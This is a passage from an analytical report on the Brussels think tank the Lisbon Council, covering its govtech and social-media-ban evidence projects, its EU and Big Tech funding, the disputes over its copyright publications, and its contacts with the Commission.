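The Lisbon Council argued for this kind of cooperation in a February 2025 policy brief, *Achieving the Digital Double Dividend*. The two dividends are better public services and a stronger European startup sector, and the brief proposes achieving both through a single European market for govtech. A startup that has sold building permit software to one city may have to win a new tender and adapt to different laws and records before it can sell to a city abroad. In a single market, it could spread its development costs over more customers, and governments would have more products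 to choose from.

The first dividend depends on whether officials want to buy what others already use. Luukas Ilves, who had left the Lisbon Council and become the Estonian government's chief information officer, told the council's 2023 summit that sharing code was easier than overcoming "not-invented-here" syndrome, a bureaucracy's reluctance to adopt something made elsewhere. Common procurement rules would not remove that reluctance. The second dividend is also uncertain, because large software companies could sell more easily across borders too and might win many of the contracts.

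Govtech4All plans to test parts of the idea. At the end of 2025, the Lisbon Council announced pilots for the next two years, including an AI sandbox, smarter procurement and a marketplace for public services. A sandbox is a controlled setting where developers can try out a system before wider use. The AI Act requires national authorities to provide sandboxes under a regulator's supervision, but the Lisbon Council did not specify in its short announcement whether this would be one of them. A successful pilot would show that a tool can work for the administrations that tried it. To find out whether the marketplace makes buying faster or cheaper, they would have to compare purchases made through it with similar purchases made in the usual way.

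### The evidence hub on social media bans

In 2026 the Lisbon Council launched the Evidence Hub on Social Media Bans for Kids, a website that collects data and research. Australia had barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms in December 2025, and some EU countries were moving towards their own bans, as the Lisbon Council (2026) noted in February.

Anyone can submit evidence. According to the Lisbon Council's *About this Website*, staff check only that a submission is relevant, is already public and matches the original publication. They do not judge whether the findings are sound, and inclusion is not an endorsement. The page defines relevance in terms of an older debate over whether platforms are legally liable for what their users post, and lists its topics as illegal content, terrorism, disinformation, hate speech and copyright. It therefore gives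 little guidance on which studies of children belong in the collection.

The same page calls the collection a "systematic review", which in research normally means that reviewers search the literature by a fixed method and assess the quality of each study. An open collection can help readers find material, but counting the studies on each side would not show which side is right, because a small survey would count as much as a large trial.

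The hub's blog has a clearer point of view. The Lisbon Council's *The Evidence Gap at the Heart of the Ban Debate* argues against a blanket ban, partly because it would cut some teenagers off from support. Its examples are LGBTQIA+ teenagers in small towns, young people with disabilities and those in remote places, who may find help online that they cannot get nearby. It also argues that a ban would push them towards less regulated platforms. These harms are plausible, and Australia's main mental health organisations opposed the ban for similar reasons. A government would still have to weigh them against any benefit to other children.

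The Lisbon Council post also cites early data from Australia, which it calls the first rigorous data on the policy, and reports that the technology was performing less well than supporters had expected. That is a good reason to doubt that the ban is easy to enforce, but it doesn't show whether the ban helps or harms teenagers. That would require comparing their sleep, mental health and friendships with those of similar teenagers who are not under a ban. If many Australian children keep their accounts, even that comparison would reveal little about the effects of a ban that platforms enforced well.

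## Who pays for it and who speaks at its events

EU grants pay for most of the Lisbon Council's work. Technology companies, nearly all of them American, help pay for the rest, and some also send speakers to its events. The organisation names its supporters, but neither its website nor its entry in the EU Transparency Register gives the amounts companies pay.

### EU grants and a rough estimate of income

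The register entry for 2023, which LobbyFacts reproduces, lists three EU grants. The largest, €1,722,700, came from Horizon Europe. The Connecting Europe Facility, which funds cross-border transport, energy and digital networks, provided €50,000, and the Digital Europe Programme, which supports the use of digital technology, provided €30,000. LobbyFacts shows the Horizon Europe grant twice with the same amount, almost certainly by mistake. With that grant counted once, the total is about €1.8 million.

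The Lisbon Council says EU projects made up roughly two-thirds of its activities in both 2021–2022 and 2024–2025. If the €1.8 million from EU projects was also two-thirds of its income in 2023, its total income that year was about €2.7 million, with about €0.9 million coming from companies, foundations and other sources.

The €0.9 million is the weakest part of this estimate. The other sources gave €1.2 million if the true share was 60%, and €0.6 million if it was 75%. The share of activities may also differ from the share of income, because a project can take a lot of staff time and bring in little money. The two-thirds may also include paid Commission contracts, which a list of grants would leave out.

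According to the auditor's opinions in the Lisbon Council's *Financial Report 2023* (2024) and *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the organisation had an operating surplus of €19,082 in 2023 and a surplus of €32,411 in 2024, so it spends nearly everything it receives. Its balance sheet total, which is what it owns and is owed rather than its yearly income, fell from €10.6 million at the end of 2023 to €4.5 million at the end of 2024. This total can vary widely for an organisation that coordinates EU projects, because the coordinator receives the Commission's payments and passes on the partners' shares. The Lisbon Council coordinates BLOSSOM, for example, a climate finance project with 28 other partners. The fall may therefore only reflect payments to partners.

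### The companies

The Lisbon Council's acknowledgements name the following companies. The list for 2022–2023 is the one in the register.

| Company | 2021–2022 | 2022–2023 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | yes | yes | yes |
| Apple | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes |
| IDC | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes |
| Nvidia | yes | yes | yes |
| Salesforce | yes | yes | yes |
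| Workday | yes | yes | no |
| Capgemini | yes | no | no |
| Amazon Web Services | no | yes | yes |
| Stripe | no | no | yes |

The group has been stable, with seven companies on all three lists. Google's support goes back furthest in the public record. It helped pay for a Lisbon Council publication in 2012. *Lobbynomics* (2015), a hostile article in the British technology news site The Register, names IBM, HP and Google as supporters in the organisation's 2013 annual report.

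The Lisbon Council thanks these companies on its website for "partnership and collaboration", which need not mean a donation. IDC was its partner in the data economy study and may be listed for that reason. Some companies supported work on subjects that affected their business. Workday supported the 2022 paper on AI and workers, and Meta and Google supported the project on copyright and AI training.

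Without amounts, outsiders cannot tell how much the organisation depends on any one funder. If the eight corporate groups on the 2022–2023 list had supplied the estimated €0.9 million in equal parts, each would have given about €110,000. But one company could have given half of it and another paid for a single event.

Other think tanks disclose more about their funding. Friends of Europe's *List of Partners in 2025* (2026) groups contributors to its projects into bands, with Google between €101,000 and €250,000 and Netflix between €51,000 and €100,000. The list leaves out membership fees, so a company's full contribution may be higher, but it shows which partners give the most to projects.

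American funding is common among Brussels think tanks. The Good Lobby's *What if US interest drives Brussels most influential think tanks* (2025) summarises an investigation in which Follow the Money journalists traced at least €115 million of about €350 million in think tank funding to American sources. Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than €7 million on leading Brussels think tanks in 2023.

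### The copyright essays that Google and the EU funded

The best-documented dispute over the Lisbon Council's funding concerns copyright. Campaign for Accountability, an American watchdog group, reported in *Google's Academic Influence in Europe* that Google and the European Commission had jointly financed a Lisbon Council study that included arguments for looser copyright rules, which Google favours. The Tech Transparency Project, the group's research arm, dates the report to 15 March 2018.

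Oracle told the magazine Fortune in 2016 that it was one of the contributors to the critic's project on Google. Oracle had its own interest in the subject, because it was suing Google at the time over the copying of Java code. That is a good reason to check the critic's claim, and readers can do so using its footnotes.

*Intellectual property and innovation*, a 2012 collection of essays edited by Ian Hargreaves, a professor at Cardiff University, and Paul Hofheinz, acknowledges on its opening page co-financing from Google and the European Commission's agency for education and culture "which made much of this research possible". The Lisbon Council therefore disclosed this funding from the start.

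Campaign for Accountability goes too far, however, when it presents the case as an example of Google helping to fund research that the European authorities had commissioned. The collection attributes the EU's support to a programme for organisations active in European citizenship. This suggests that the EU gave the Lisbon Council a general grant rather than commissioning a study of copyright.

The collection consists of a foreword by Hargreaves and nine essays by lawyers, academics and entrepreneurs, and uses no statistical method. Hargreaves lists three views the essays share: the present system is not working, copyright should still survive, and a better balance is possible. He also writes that "no one defends the system as it is". Publishers and record companies did defend much of it at the time, so the essays are better read as a case for reform than as a survey of opinion.

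Google had a direct interest in that case. Hargreaves wanted to make the automated analysis of texts and data easier, and Campaign for Accountability points out that European law was then limiting Google's scanning of library books. But in an earlier review for the British government, he had declined to recommend American-style "fair use", an open-ended defence that Google preferred and that courts can apply to new kinds of copying, because he thought proposing it would guarantee political inaction for another generation. That review already contained his main recommendations, so Google's money for the later collection can't explain them.

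A more serious problem is that the table of contents did not tell readers that Google had supported one of the essayists, although they could see that the company had helped to pay for the book. Cédric Manara, who wrote the chapter on France, is listed as an associate professor of law at the EDHEC business school. According to Campaign for Accountability, he received a Google research award in 2010, wrote another paper with Google's funding in 2012, and joined the company as senior copyright counsel in 2013. The group reports this in a passage about a different organisation and does not connect it with the Lisbon Council's essays.

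The group's broader complaint is that the Commission may lack procedures to keep officials from being influenced unwittingly. The collection's launch gives this complaint some support. Neelie Kroes, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, was the opening speaker at the Lisbon Council's *Intellectual Property and Innovation Summit* in September 2012, and Hargreaves then presented the collection. Kroes could have learned who had paid for it by opening the book, but people who only heard the speeches might not have known.

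Campaign for Accountability quotes a Berlin institute defending its independence from Google but includes no response from the Lisbon Council. The collection has the organisation's usual notice that the ideas are the individual authors' own.

### The 2015 copyright index

Three years later the Lisbon Council published a second work on copyright, *The 2015 Intellectual Property and Economic Growth Index* (Gibert, 2015), which drew heavier criticism for its methods. Campaign for Accountability's complaint does not concern the index. Benjamin Gibert, a Lisbon Council fellow, set out to test whether countries with broader exceptions to copyright grow faster. He scored eight countries from 1 to 10 on what their statutes let people copy without permission. The United States came first with 8.13 and France last with 4.38. He then compared the scores with economic data for 1993 to 2010 and reported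 that output grew faster in countries with more flexible copyright laws, even in publishing and broadcasting.

The comparison used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is based on whether, in each pair of countries, the one with the higher copyright score also has the higher economic figure. Gibert left Japan out of his final results, and Germany and Sweden had equal scores, so 20 pairs remained. His strongest result, for total pay in the market economy, corresponds to 19 pairs in the expected order and one reversed. The weakest results in his table correspond to 17 pairs in the expected order and three reversed.

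A single test would seldom show agreement that close by chance. But Ford counted 462 such tests, half with Japan and half without, in *The Lisbon Council's 2015 Intellectual Property and Economic Growth Index* (2015), written for the Phoenix Center, an American think tank. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 23 significant results, and Ford counted 22. The expected number is approximate because many of the tests overlap, but the comparison removes most of the support for Gibert's conclusion.

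George Ford also found that Gibert had described the amounts as US dollars when each country's figures were still in its own currency. In 2010 a dollar was worth 6.7 Swedish kronor, so Sweden's economy looked almost seven times as large as it should have. The "growth rates" had the same problem, because Gibert had calculated them as increases in money, not as percentages. Sweden is one of the smaller economies in the group but scored fairly well on copyright, so the mistake probably strengthened the correlation. Japan, with its figures in yen, looked so unusual that Gibert excluded it as an outlier.

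As a further check, Ford replaced the copyright scores with the number of guns per person and got 25 significant results out of 231, more than the copyright scores had produced. He wanted to show how easily the method finds meaningless patterns.

Lawyers also objected that the score ignored how courts apply statutes. Wolters Kluwer's *Flexibility. Is it all a matter of methodology and assumptions?*, a blog post by a Dutch copyright expert, reports that Gibert confirmed by email that he had scored only the text of the statutes. The expert was astonished that the Netherlands ranked below France, because Dutch courts allow many uses, such as quoting an image, that are difficult in France.

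Gibert had already revised the index in May 2015, after comments from readers, to exclude all reforms made after 2002. The change put the Netherlands above France, but the index still left out court decisions. He wrote that the overall conclusions had not changed. Ford disagreed, because the number of significant results with Japan excluded had fallen from nearly 40 in the first version to seven. In a footnote, Gibert advised caution and recommended a larger sample, but he put the growth claims in the main findings.

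Ford also goes too far when he writes that the results are better read as evidence that copyright flexibility and growth are unrelated. A test on seven or eight countries would miss most real effects, and data in mixed currencies cannot support a conclusion either way, so the index doesn't settle whether the two are related.

### Watchdogs and the organisation's reply

Other critics focus more on the funding than on particular papers. *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy et al., 2021), written for Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, includes the Lisbon Council in a table of 14 think tanks and other policy groups with close ties to large technology companies. AALEP's *Think Tanks & NGOs and Big Tech Firms* lists the same 14 groups and names Google, Facebook and Apple beside the Lisbon Council.

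The Lisbon Council's own acknowledgements for 2021–2022 also name Amazon, Nvidia and others. Bank and colleagues noted that Amazon had declared ties to only three think tanks in Europe, none of them the Lisbon Council, and doubted that the list was complete. The acknowledgements support that doubt, although Amazon may have begun its support later in the period. Readers who relied on the company's declaration would not have learned of it.

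A think tank's presence in the table is evidence that it received funding, but doesn't show that its work is biased. Bank and colleagues criticise only other groups in detail, such as ECIPE, which published a Google-sponsored estimate that new platform rules would cost the European economy €85 billion. They also concede that some think tanks with many technology donors, including Bruegel, produce moderate or balanced work. They worry that dependence on such donors will gradually influence what a think tank writes about laws that affect those donors. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing a think tank's papers from before and after a donor began funding it.

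In an earlier article, *Big Tech Lobbying*, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that think tanks often hid their corporate supporters altogether. The Lisbon Council does not do this, so it can fairly claim to be more open than the groups in that article, though it is less open than Friends of Europe.

The Lisbon Council responds to such criticism in its register entry, stating that because its funding is diverse, it "does not represent or seek to represent any individual or interest" and spends nothing on lobbying. Having a mix of funders protects an organisation from the wishes of any one of them, but less so when several want similar things. Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple compete with one another, yet all would gain from lighter rules for large platforms. The claim about lobbying also depends on how lobbying is defined. LobbyFacts labels all 30 people in the organisation's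 entry as lobbyists, because the register covers research and events intended to influence policy as well as private meetings with officials.

### Speakers

Speakers from companies on the Lisbon Council's donor lists have appeared at several of its events on AI. Eve Andersson of Google spoke in 2018, and Nikki Pope of Nvidia took part in a roundtable on AI safety in February 2025. Sebastian Nowozin of Google DeepMind and Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, spoke in late 2025. Google and Nvidia were both listed as supporters for 2024–2025. Campaign for Accountability's notes also link the Lisbon Council to a 2015 speech in Brussels by Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, which predates the organisation's work on AI.

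The organisation has also hosted or published many people from outside these companies. Kroes and Hargreaves spoke at the 2012 summit. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, contributed to the essays and sat on the advisory board of the Open Rights Group, a British campaign for digital rights. The MEP Dragoş Tudorache joined the roundtable on AI and workers in December 2022. Věra Jourová, the Commission vice-president for values and transparency, took part in an online town hall on democracy in the digital age in October 2020. Earlier that year Veronica Gaffey, who chaired the board that checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, attended an event on the use of data in policymaking.

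A company benefits from such an event even if nobody changes their mind, because its staff can make their case to officials without requesting a meeting. But a handful of names is not enough to show that donors get more than their share of speaking time. Showing that would require counting all the speakers over several years and comparing donors with similar companies that give nothing. Google and Nvidia are also obvious choices for a discussion of AI, whoever funds the event.

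### Meetings with the Commission

LobbyFacts, which draws on the Commission's own records, lists 20 meetings between the Lisbon Council and senior Commission figures, none with AI in its title. Five took place after the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Their subjects were democracy, relations with the United States, the rule of law and, at two dinners in 2023, the EU's general agenda. At each dinner the Lisbon Council was one of 14 think tanks that met Bjoern Seibert of President Ursula von der Leyen's staff. The titles are only a few words long, so AI may have come up at any of these meetings, and the organisation may have discussed the Act with lower-level officials.

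The Lisbon Council's publications and its meetings with officials overlap most clearly on copyright. Gibert's index first appeared in March 2015, and on 19 March the Lisbon Council met Commissioner Andrus Ansip and two of his staff. The listed subject was "Digital Single Market, copyright". In May the Commission announced plans to reform copyright law and give people wider online access to works across the EU.

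The Lisbon Council therefore met Ansip, the responsible commissioner, while he was preparing a policy it had just written about. The record does not show what anyone said at the meeting or whether Ansip had read the index. The Commission had other reasons to act, because differing national copyright rules were an obvious obstacle to a single digital market. The evidence of influence would be stronger if the Commission had changed a draft of its plan after the meeting to match a proposal found only in the Lisbon Council's papers.
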